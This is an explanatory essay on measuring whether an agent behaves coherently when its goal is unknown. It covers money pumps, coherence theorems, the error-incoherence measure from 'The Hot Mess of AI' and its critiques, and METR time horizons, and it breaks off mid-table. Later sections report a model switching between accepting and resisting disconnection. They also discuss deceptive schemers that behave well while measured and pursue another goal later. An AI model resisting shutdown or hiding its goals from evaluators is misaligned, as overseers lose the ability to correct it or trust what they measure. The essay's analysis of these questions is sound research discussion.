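# Measuring whether an agent behaves coherently when its goal is unknown

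## What coherence means and why any behaviour fits some goal

An agent behaves coherently, roughly, when its actions fit together as the pursuit of some goal. Economists test shoppers for coherence, zoologists assume it when they ask what an animal's display is for, and AI researchers want to know whether a system that goes wrong is pursuing the wrong goal or only making mistakes. An observer who knows the goal can measure coherence fairly simply by counting how often the agent reaches it. When nobody knows the goal, a low score may mean that the agent is confused or that it is pursuing a different goal.

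In *Distraction, Displacement and Alarm*, Radford (1986) describes watching a lapwing on its eggs as a man approached with a terrier. When they were still about 200 metres away, the bird left the nest and ran out to trail a wing in front of them. An observer who assumed the bird's goal was to avoid dogs, or to keep its eggs warm, would call this a mistake. The behaviour makes sense once the observer guesses that the bird is protecting its eggs by posing as easy prey. Naturalists have described this display since at least 1861, according to *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution*, and they interpret it as a feigned injury that lures predators away from eggs or young.

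Then a grazing sheep approached. This time the lapwing stayed on its eggs until the sheep was two metres away, then pretended to have a broken wing. The sheep did not respond, since sheep do not chase birds. The lapwing took off and dived at it, screaming, and with its mate's help turned it aside. Someone who logged only the movements would think the bird erratic, because it left early for one animal, late for another, and switched methods halfway through. Yet all of these actions fit a single policy of protecting the eggs.

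### Agents, policies and goals

An agent is anything whose behaviour an observer can describe as choosing among actions, such as the lapwing, a shopper, a company or an AI system. Calling something an agent doesn't imply that it is conscious. An agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that determines what it does in each situation. A utility function assigns each outcome a numerical score, with higher scores for outcomes the agent prefers. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every score or adding a million to each doesn't change the preferences they represent.

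For behaviour that unfolds over time, researchers often use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of the environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the chances of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function then gives a number at every step, and the agent's goal is the total over time. The lapwing's pasture would make a tiny MDP. Suppose the states are "dog near nest", "dog gone" and "eggs lost", and suppose that sitting still leads from the first to "eggs lost" with a chance of 0.4, while trailing a wing cuts the chance to 0.1. If each minute with intact eggs earns 1 and each minute without them earns 0, trailing the wing has the higher expected total. (The numbers are invented.)

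In that example the reward depends only on the current state, but the definition of a utility function doesn't require this. An "outcome" can be the final state, or it can be the entire history leading to that state, including every action the agent took. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from allowing outcomes to be entire histories.

### Five things people call coherence

"Coherence" can mean at least five things. The first is agreement between repeated runs, meaning that an agent given the same task ten times does the same thing each time, or at least makes the same mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studied the lack of such agreement in AI models as error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs. The second is choice consistency, the absence of contradictions among an agent's choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The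 third is goal-directedness, or how well an observer can predict the agent's behaviour by supposing that it pursues some goal. The fourth is that the agent's parts, whether employees, habits or modules, do not work against each other. The fifth, often meant when people discuss AI systems, is that the system succeeds at long tasks without losing track of what it is doing.

A rock does very well on some of these. It does the same thing on every run, it never contradicts itself because it never chooses, and its parts don't conflict. But it cannot finish a task of any length. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the error-incoherence work, makes this point with a rock and a broken model that gives the same output for every input. A researcher on the original paper replied that the word had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact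 name.

The opposite case is a good player of rock-paper-scissors. The best policy against a strong opponent is to throw each shape at random a third of the time, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. Ten runs of this policy will differ, so they will score low on a measure of agreement between runs. Yet the choices do not contradict each other, because all three throws have the same expected result against an opponent who also randomises. We can even predict the proportions from the goal of winning. A commenter on the critique raised this problem for optimal players of any game in which the best strategy is mixed, and added that exploration and creative writing also call for variation.

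Large companies show how the remaining senses differ. Another commenter judged Google less coherent today than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can now do vastly more. The commenter meant how well the parts work together compared with how well those same parts could work together, and whether small rearrangements would yield easy gains. Similarly, a student who crams a chapter of mathematics can now solve the exercises but has barely connected the new theorems to everything else they understand. Ability at long tasks can therefore rise while the fit between parts gets worse. The 2023 survey that asked experts to rate coherence did not separate several of these meanings, and neither does much of the argument about AI.

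### Why every behaviour fits some goal

Without further conditions, any behaviour fits some goal perfectly. This is a problem for measuring goal-directedness, which seems the natural sense of coherence to measure when the goal is unknown. An observer would search possible goals for the one the agent's behaviour serves best and report how well it fits, so they would always report a perfect fit.

Take a creature that lies on the ground and twitches: left, left, right, left. Give it 1 point for each twitch that matches this list and 0 for any that does not. The creature scores 4 out of 4, and no other sequence scores more than 3. It is a flawless maximiser of that utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gave the general recipe, which others had found earlier. Write *h* for the history so far and *a* for the next action,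 and set

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's actual policy receives a reward of 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it receives less in total. If the agent's actions can end the episode, this may fail, because one deviation might prolong the episode and let the agent collect more reward. Setting the reward to zero after the first deviation fixes this. The same construction works for lapwings, chess programs and bottle caps.

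A utility function that gives every outcome the same score makes every policy optimal, including one that acts at random. The environment can have the same effect even when the utility function scores outcomes differently. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so nothing it does brings cheese nearer, and whatever it does is optimal. A purely behavioural definition that does not exclude such cases makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

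So the bare question "does this agent maximise some utility function?" has the answer yes before anyone has looked at the agent.

### The money pump

Many writers on rationality and AI nonetheless hold that maximising a utility function is a demanding standard, and that a muddled agent loses out by failing to meet it. The usual demonstration is the money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a cent to have pineapple instead. The diner then accepts two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one cent less.

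No set of scores could fit these preferences, because onion would need a higher score than pineapple, pineapple than mushroom, and mushroom than onion. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which each swap costs a penny, so each round of three swaps costs three pence, and the seller can repeat the rounds until the agent has no money left. The textbook warns that this simple form has a serious flaw, and turns to the theory of choices made in sequence. The flaw is that an agent who knows all three offers are coming can see that accepting them means paying three pence to end up with the slice it already has, and can refuse the first swap.

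In a second example from Yudkowsky, Alice loses out without a seller planning to exploit her. She starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3, and no single exchange rate would justify all three trades. Decision theorists call her strategy dominated because another one, doing nothing, would have left her at least as well off in every respect she cares about and better off in at least one.

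Yudkowsky generalises from cases like these that if an agent is not throwing away things it wants, an observer must be able to describe it as trading them off at consistent rates, which amount to a utility function. When outcomes depend on chance, the observer describes the agent as maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. If an orange is worth 2 apples and a plum half an apple, then a coin flip that gives one orange on heads and three plums on tails is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, and an agent with these values should give up one apple for it.

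Yudkowsky acknowledges that consistency does not determine what an agent should want. It also doesn't require the agent to have a specific number in mind. A hospital administrator who accepts every option that costs under $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option above $600,000, with no options in between, acts consistently with any price in that gap. Full consistency also takes too much computation in complicated problems, but he adds that a machine much more capable than its observers would still look consistent to them because they couldn't spot its remaining mistakes.

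### What the money pump proves

Shah disputes the step from maximising expected utility to being dangerous. In the argument he opposes, inconsistent agents lose out, and very intelligent agents will not lose out in ways people can notice, so people should model them as maximisers of expected utility, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah accepts the modelling step. But if every policy maximises some utility function, learning that an AI system maximises one rules out no behaviour, and the twitching creature is as good a maximiser as a machine that seeks resources. The machine is dangerous because it steers towards an outcome, and concluding that an AI system will do this requires a further premise. Shah leaves open that people may well choose to build agents of that kind, but he objects to deriving this behaviour from intelligence alone.

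The same argument applies to the money pump. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not money-pumped the traveller, because the traveller wanted to visit Paris. Likewise, the diner may have wanted to spend an evening swapping pizza. A cycle counts as a loss only if the observer has already assumed that only slices and cents matter, and that a mushroom slice after three swaps is the same outcome as one before them.

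Katja Grace accepts this logic but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. She says an argument can matter without ruling out any behaviour, since it may make some behaviour more likely. She also says that behaviour an observer can explain as coherent may still be incoherent given what the agent actually prefers. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that includes classes it cannot attend. An observer could explain this by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But if its internal mechanism favours a better membership and more money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, then both the program and whoever built it have a reason to change it. Competition from less wasteful agents would add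 to the pressure to change.

Grace also answers the worry that "preferences inside" is an empty phrase. Her example is two cars parked in driveways, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. An observer who saw only the cars would record identical behaviour, yet the second car is likely to drive off once the quarrel ends. Grace concedes that it is not clear exactly which inner states of a machine should count as preferences.

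She expects the pressure towards coherence to leave agents with preferences close to their original ones, but with fewer conflicts. A creature that trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. A firm that rotates three chief executives with different plans wastes effort on reversals, and would move further in some direction under any one of them. So resolving such conflicts should tend to make behaviour look more goal-directed. Training plausibly adds to this, because grading an agent on later results penalises actions that undo each other.

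Nobody has shown how strong the pressure on agents to become coherent is. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; primary author Grace) lists four conditions for an agent to correct an inconsistency in its preferences: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make correcting it worthwhile, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices between gambles.

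In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step of the argument in a post called *there are no coherence theorems*. People commonly cite theorems as proof that an agent must be representable as maximising expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley went through the cited theorems and found that none of them proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about lotteries, meaning options with chances attached. The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, and it does not involve dominated strategies.

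Thornley focuses most on the axiom of completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. Often it would not, and then the person has a gap in their preferences. This gap could expose them to a money pump, in which they swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. They can avoid this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. That rule blocks the second swap, and since they have no preference between the egg alone and the album, following it does not go against anything they want.

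Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book of money-pump arguments, objected in the comments that a rational agent should consider only the options still within reach. At the second swap, the egg with the dollar is no longer on offer, so it is no reason to refuse the egg alone. Thornley answered that he was asking what advanced artificial agents will do, not what rationality requires of them. Other readers found the title absurd. One compared it to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions might fail. There was also some practical support for leaving gaps, since closing every one takes thought and closing them carelessly can create the cycles that a money pump exploits.

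Thornley seems to be right about the content of the theorems, but whether capable AI systems would keep such gaps is an open question. The possibility of gaps already complicates measurement. If an agent picks the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday, it may have contradicted itself, be indifferent, or have no settled preference between the two, and we can't tell which from those two choices alone.

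### Three ways to make the question non-trivial

Everyone in this dispute can agree that some goals should be ruled out. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), notes that any such measure needs a way to exclude utility functions that overfit one policy's behaviour. Researchers have three main ways to do this, and many methods combine them.

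The first is to restrict what a goal may be about. If utility can depend only on which fruit Alice holds, and more fruit is better, then her trades are a mistake, and we cannot justify them by saying that she enjoys trading. The money pump argument relies on a restriction like this, which is usually left unstated. The restriction can be wrong, since people do care about histories, such as whether they have kept their promises or visited Paris. It can also make optimality trivial in a different way. If goals may refer only to the creature's location, and twitching never changes its location, then every pattern of twitches is optimal for every permitted goal, just as for the stone and its cheese. MEG handles simple cases of this sort by measuring how much better a goal predicts the actions than random choice does, so a goal that the agent cannot affect gets no credit.

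Another way is to penalise complicated goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, defines a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as pursuing a goal. The twitching robot fails this test, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world and then looks up which twitches the robot's goal rewards. Even if the robot made a hundred arbitrary left-or-right twitches, listing them would take a hundred bits, and a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches would have to contain the same hundred bits, so using a goal would not shorten the description. Treating a chess program as trying to win shortens the description a great deal, because that one goal predicts its moves across millions of positions.

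Shah objected that if the test is which model works best for a particular observer, it counts too many things as goal-directed. Some of his relatives, for example, predict their laptops best by assuming the laptop wants something. The shortest-program version of the test doesn't depend on the observer, but it does depend on the choice of programming language, though only up to a fixed constant. In small environments, researchers can put a concrete penalty on complex goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) generates simple reward functions at random, for instance by giving reward in only a small fraction of states, and scores a policy higher the more of these functions it is optimal or nearly optimal for.

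The remaining way is to require the goal to predict behaviour in situations that were not used to choose it. A utility function copied from Monday's twitches does not predict Tuesday's. Shah's recipe avoids this problem only because it starts from the complete policy, with an entry for every possible history, which no observer has. By contrast, an observer who had seen only the lapwing's response to the terrier could have guessed that the bird was protecting its eggs. That guess would have given some reason to expect that the bird would not sit quietly while a sheep trampled the nest, though it would not have predicted the dive or the two-metre wait. Radford also knew beforehand what lapwings do, so his account illustrates the idea but does not test it. For a test, someone would have to write the prediction down before the sheep arrives.

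## Repeating the same task to see whether errors are consistent

The simplest test of coherence is to give an agent the same task many times and compare the results. The observer doesn't need to know or guess the agent's goal. If a chatbot answers a question with "A" in six runs and "B" in four, the amount of variation is the same whichever answer is right. But the observer does have to decide what counts as the same result. Two programs with different variable names differ as text but may pass the same tests.

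An observer can repeat a task and measure how much the agent's answers vary without assuming anything about its goal. But the observer has to know the right answer to measure how far the agent's typical answer is from it.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians have long divided a predictor's error along these lines. Bias is the distance from the target to the average answer, and variance is the spread of the individual answers around that average. When error is a squared distance, the two parts add up exactly:

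error = bias² + variance

In the classical bias-variance decomposition, the variation comes from training a model several times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model fixed and looked at how its answers varied randomly between runs. They defined error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if every run makes the same mistake, and 1 if the average answer is right and all the error comes from variation between runs.

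If a question has two options, A and B, and A is right, we can write an answer of A as (1, 0) and an answer of B as (0, 1). The Brier score, a standard measure of prediction error, is the squared distance from the right answer, so a run that answers A scores 0 and a run that answers B scores 1² + 1² = 2.

Suppose one model is right in 4 of 10 runs. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.6), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The squared distance from that average is also 0.72 for each of the four A runs, and 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 for each of the six B runs. The variance is the average of these squared distances, 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48. A second model is right in 9 of 10 runs, and the same steps give the second row below.

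| Right answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.4 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

The second model has far less error and far less variance than the first. But variance makes up nine tenths of its error, so its error-incoherence is higher.

### Why the measure tracks accuracy

The values 0.4 and 0.9 are also the two models' accuracies, and this is no coincidence. If a model is right with probability p on a two-option question, then

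bias² = 2(1 − p)²

variance = 2p(1 − p)

error = 2(1 − p)

and variance divided by error is p. On a single question of this kind, error-incoherence is simply accuracy under another name. (At p = 1 there is no error to divide, so the measure is undefined.)

For a set of questions, the team adds up the variances and divides by the sum of the errors. With two-option questions this gives Σp(1 − p) / Σ(1 − p), the average accuracy with each question weighted by its error. Questions the model always gets right don't affect the result, and questions it always gets wrong move it towards zero.

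With four options, accuracy no longer determines the measure, because the wrong answers can all be the same or be spread over three options. The measure lies between p and (1 + 2p)/3, where p is the accuracy, so both limits rise with accuracy. A model that is right in 4 of 10 runs scores 0.4 if it always makes the same mistake and 0.6 if its mistakes are spread evenly.

This makes it hard to interpret any claim that larger models are more or less coherent. Suppose a small model gets a hard two-option question right 10% of the time and a larger model gets it right 40% of the time. Error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.4 only because the larger model has partly learned the answer. When most questions are easy, error-incoherence can fall as models improve. Suppose a small model gets each of nine questions right 80% of the time and always misses a tenth, while a larger model gets each of the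 nine right 99% of the time but still always misses the tenth. Error-incoherence falls from 0.51 to 0.08 because the tenth question now accounts for nearly all the error.

The main results in *The Hot Mess of AI* use a different error measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) version, which is based on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. The team found that the Brier version behaved similarly. When answers are single letters, the KL version also rises with accuracy. On a two-option question with accuracy p, it is about p/(1 − p) up to p = 1/2 and close to 1 above that, given the tiny correction the team used to avoid infinite logarithms. This link to accuracy is weaker when a model states probabilities instead of choosing a letter, as the frontier models did in the main results. A model that gives A a 60% chance in every run has no variance, however often it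 would have picked A.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In summer 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also included SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems to fix, and safety questions on topics such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

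Every question had at least 30 runs. On GPQA and MMLU, the prompts used ten sets of worked examples, with three runs for each, so some of the variance comes from sensitivity to the prompt. A small sample makes bias look larger than it is. With ten runs, the second model in the table would appear, on average, to have a squared bias of 0.038 instead of 0.02. The team drew repeated subsamples from 100 runs of o3-mini and found that the totals stabilized at around 30 runs, though the figures for individual questions may not have.

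They then sorted the questions by how much a model wrote before answering, or by how many actions it took on the software problems, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length across the models and kinds of task. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, the different sizes of Qwen3 had nearly the same error-incoherence at any given length, although the larger ones were more accurate. Results on the safety questions were noisier, and the team left question sets with no noticeable trend out of its multiple-choice plots.

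Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, so rising accuracy can't explain this pattern. The failures must have been distributed differently. If a model always gets eight of ten two-option questions right and always gets the other two wrong, its accuracy is 0.8 and its error-incoherence is 0. If it gets each of ten other questions right half the time, both are 0.5. The groups with long reasoning seem to resemble the second set more than the first.

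Models may reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could produce the trend without length having any effect of its own. That wouldn't make the result trivial, because harder tasks can produce more mistakes without producing more variance. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the measure counts it as bias. One commenter thought the result was trivial because they treated all mistakes as variance.

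To control for difficulty, the team split the runs on each question at that question's median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, while average accuracy was about the same in both halves. On SWE-bench, the team scored each unit test (a small automatic check on the code) as 1 or 0, and for such scores error-incoherence is exactly the average pass rate weighted by error. If the long runs have the same average pass rate as the short runs but a higher weighted average, they must be failing different tests on different occasions, while the short runs tend to fail the same ones.

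*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but explains it differently. For many questions, short plausible arguments may support fewer of the answer options than long ones. Suppose the obvious formula in a physics problem leads to B in two lines, while longer derivations reach A, C or D depending on the approximation. Any model's answers would then vary more across long runs than across short ones, because of how the question is built. Splitting runs by median length controls for the question, but not for which answers an argument of a given length can reach.

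Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that longer reasoning causes inconsistent errors. When the team raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. When reasoning happened to run long, error-incoherence was higher. The team suggests that a bigger budget helps models go back and correct themselves. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU error-incoherence was higher when the count was higher. Length is therefore a good predictor of inconsistent errors, but whether it causes them remains open.

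### Mixed results with model size

To compare models by size, the team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions. Results were broadly similar for the Gemma3 and Llama3 families, except that Llama3 did not show the upward trend on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

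The paper's abstract nonetheless emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM called this selective. He pointed out that Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the hardest, and he thought the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise. A co-author of the paper replied that the balance of evidence depends on how much weight each experiment gets. The language models gave mixed results, while an artificial task and a survey of people's opinions both suggested that incoherence rises with size.

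The revised blog post for *The Hot Mess of AI* reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, which fairly describes the language-model results. Because the measure is so closely tied to accuracy, its fall on easy questions and its rise on hard ones could both come from larger models knowing more answers.

### An artificial optimiser

The team designed the artificial task to study goal pursuit when the goal is known exactly. They wrote a program that walks down a bowl-shaped mathematical function in four dimensions, taking steps of fixed length. The function curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. They recorded 20,000 of these walks, then trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict the program's next step as a string of digits. In the test, each model had to descend on its own from 4,096 starting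 points, taking 2,048 steps from each.

Error-incoherence rose during the walk for models of all sizes, and larger models reduced bias much faster than variance. The smallest models eventually could no longer follow the path and stalled, which kept their variance down. The team concluded that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

In this experiment, the models always chose the most likely digit, so a second run from the same starting point would have been identical. All the variance came from using different starting points, so it has a different meaning here than in the other experiments. The choice of starting points also affects the bias. If they surround the bottom of the bowl evenly, a model that never moved would have almost no bias, because its final positions would average out near the bottom. Its results would look like those of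 a model that had learned the objective but couldn't reach it.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a different objection, that the small models' bias is a lack of ability. It argues that they end up in the wrong place because they predict steps badly, and that nothing suggests they are aiming for a different target. David Johnston, who defended parts of the paper in the comments, thought the critic had missed the main result. He read the faster fall in bias as evidence that models learn the right target first, though he was unsure how strong that evidence was or how good the test was.

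### Averaging several runs

Running the model several times and averaging the answers reduces variance. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence fell.

In the earlier example, averaging nine runs of the model that is right 90% of the time cuts its variance from 0.18 to 0.02, which lowers its error from 0.20 to 0.04 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. For the model that is right 40% of the time, averaging nine runs lowers error-incoherence from 0.4 to 0.07 but error only from 1.20 to 0.77, so the model becomes consistently wrong. Averaging is also hard to apply to an AI system acting in the world, since it can't send nine versions of an email and average them. The team expects other kinds of error correction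 to help in a similar way.

### Measuring variation without a target

Some questions have no answer key. The team rewrote the safety questions without their multiple-choice options, so models had to reply in their own words. They discarded the reasoning and passed each final answer to an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. For each question, they averaged the 30 lists and measured each list's squared distance from the average.

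This is the same calculation that gave 0.48 for the first model in the table, with longer lists in place of (1, 0) and (0, 1). It doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it works for an agent whose goal is unknown. With few exceptions, the variation grew with the length of the reasoning, as it had on the tests with answer keys.

Without a target answer, variance does not separate good variation from bad. A model that is right in 6 of 10 runs has the same variance as one that is right in 4. The distances also depend on the embedding model. Two answers that agree may be far apart because one is wordier, and two that differ by a single "not" may be close together. The figures also measure what models write about being disconnected, which may differ from what they would do. In one multiple-choice example, Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and resisting disconnection in almost every run,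 but the team picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the data.

Some agents should vary their behavior, as a good rock-paper-scissors player does, and whether they look inconsistent depends on what the observer records. If the observer records throws and treats rock as the target, the player's error-incoherence is 0.5. If the observer instead records each throw's expected result, there is no variance. The authors have since clarified that their measure covers only errors, not how similar an agent's successful attempts are. A chess program that wins with a different opening each time would therefore have no errors to measure. But the observer can count those wins as successes only by knowing that the program was trying to win.

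### Telling a wrong goal from a muddle

The team wanted to learn what the failures of advanced AI will look like. An AI system that steadily pursues the wrong goal should show bias, while one that pursues no particular goal should show variance. Johnston cites an agent that learned to run to the right in a platform game when its designers wanted it to fetch a coin. That agent would make the same kind of error on every run, so almost all of its error would be bias.

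The reverse inference, from consistent errors to a goal, is weaker. A model that has learned a false fact about chemistry will also make the same error on every run, without having a goal. High variance doesn't rule out goals either. A system could adopt a different wrong goal at the start of each run and pursue it skilfully, and its results would vary between runs like those of an incoherent system. Checking whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other would distinguish the two, but one author acknowledged in reply to the critique that they had not studied this. Johnston doubts that a system that changes goals between runs could be stable, since an agent that loses track of its state from one day to the next would probably lose its goal as well.

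RobertM asked readers to consider a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its error-incoherence is over 99.9%, and he saw no reason to find that reassuring. The author thought it was a better position, because any goal the model pursued that nobody had trained into it would probably differ between copies and over time. That is somewhat reassuring if the worry is many copies working together on a hidden plan, but less so if one bad run can do irreversible harm. The authors compare such failures to industrial accidents.

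They also disagreed about deceptive schemers, systems that behave well under observation so they can pursue another goal later. According to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the paper more or less assumes that these don't exist. The author replied that a schemer fits the framework easily because it reliably brings about an outcome people don't want, so its failures are bias. That is correct if the test includes the moment when the schemer acts on its other goal. During an ordinary test, however, it gives the expected answers, and any errors it makes are genuine mistakes, which may well be inconsistent. As RobertM pointed out in a later comment, a schemer can look "incoherent" and friendly for as long as it is being measured.

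Johnston's defence of the project starts from the expectation, held by some people who worry about AI, that competence will carry over to new situations better than good goals will. If they are right, a capable system in an unfamiliar situation will competently pursue the wrong goal, so its failures should be consistent. If competence gives out first, there is no particular reason to expect consistent failures. High variance with low bias is therefore some evidence against the worrying view. Johnston himself thought it would be well calibrated to call the evidence "extremely weak" and to welcome the fact that someone had found a way to study the question at all.

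The paper also makes a theoretical argument for expecting incoherent behaviour. It argues that among all dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to a rule, those that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero", meaning that the probability of picking one at random is zero. RobertM answered with a rebuttal written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, which observed that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet language models produce it because developers train them to and do not pick them at random. The author agreed and said that this was the point, since nearly every useful property takes hard work to achieve. But then the argument gives no reason to expect goal pursuit to be harder to train than grammar.

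RobertM added that AI companies are already working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. The author replied that this work reduces total error but does not particularly push the remaining error toward either bias or variance. The paper also separates two kinds of bias. The first is the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what people intended. According to the paper, its own tasks probably had little of the second kind. Where training rewards the wrong thing, however, that kind is likely to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model gets closer to whatever its training rewards.

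After the criticism, the authors changed their terminology and softened some claims. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* defines an AI's "incoherence", while the later version defines its "error-incoherence". The blog post now calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", and the authors added a paragraph conceding that the method needs well-defined targets. The new name is better but still broad. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single figure combines at least three kinds of breakdown with different causes and remedies.

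### Time horizons

One commenter found it ridiculous to suggest that models are getting less coherent when AI companies are competing to build models that keep working on longer and longer tasks. The commenter had in mind measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

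METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and estimates how long the horizons take to double. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models were quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* had already noted that even the updated task set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

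The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human task times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. He could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

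A time horizon measures how often a model succeeds, while error-incoherence measures how much of its error comes from variation between runs, so both can rise at once. For example, a model might complete half of a set of tasks, each scored as pass or fail. Its error-incoherence is 0 if it completes the same half every time, and 0.5 if it completes each task in half of its runs. The time horizon is the same in both cases, but a user who can check the results and try again would much prefer the second model.

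With pass-or-fail scoring, error-incoherence cannot exceed the average success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. The highest possible error-incoherence on those tasks therefore rose from 0.13 to 0.35, and in October at least 65% of the error was still bias. On tasks of two to four hours, success rose from 23% to 46%, so the highest possible error-incoherence rose from 0.23 to 0.46.

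That isn't evidence that the agents fail in a consistent way, or that they are pursuing something, because a pass-or-fail score treats all failures as the same result. An agent that fails a task in thirty different ways over thirty runs would count as perfectly consistent. To find out how the agents of 2026 fail on day-long tasks, researchers would have to repeat each task many times and compare what went wrong in each run, as the embedding measure does for short written answers.

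## Testing choices for contradictions without naming a goal

Repeating a task shows how much an agent varies when its situation stays the same. Economists have a test that compares choices made in different situations without needing a correct answer or a guess at the agent's goal. They give the agent a series of budgets at different prices, record what it buys each time, and check whether the purchases contradict each other.

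The test relies on revealed preference, which means inferring an agent's preferences from what it chose and what else it could have chosen. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, the shopper likes A at least as much as B. If B would have cost less, the shopper likes A more, because they could have bought B plus a little extra and still chose A.

### A contradiction in two shopping trips

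Suppose a shopper spends 10 coins on bread and cheese on Monday, and another 10 on Tuesday after the prices have changed.

| Day | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 bread, 4 cheese | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 bread, 2 cheese | 10 | 8 |

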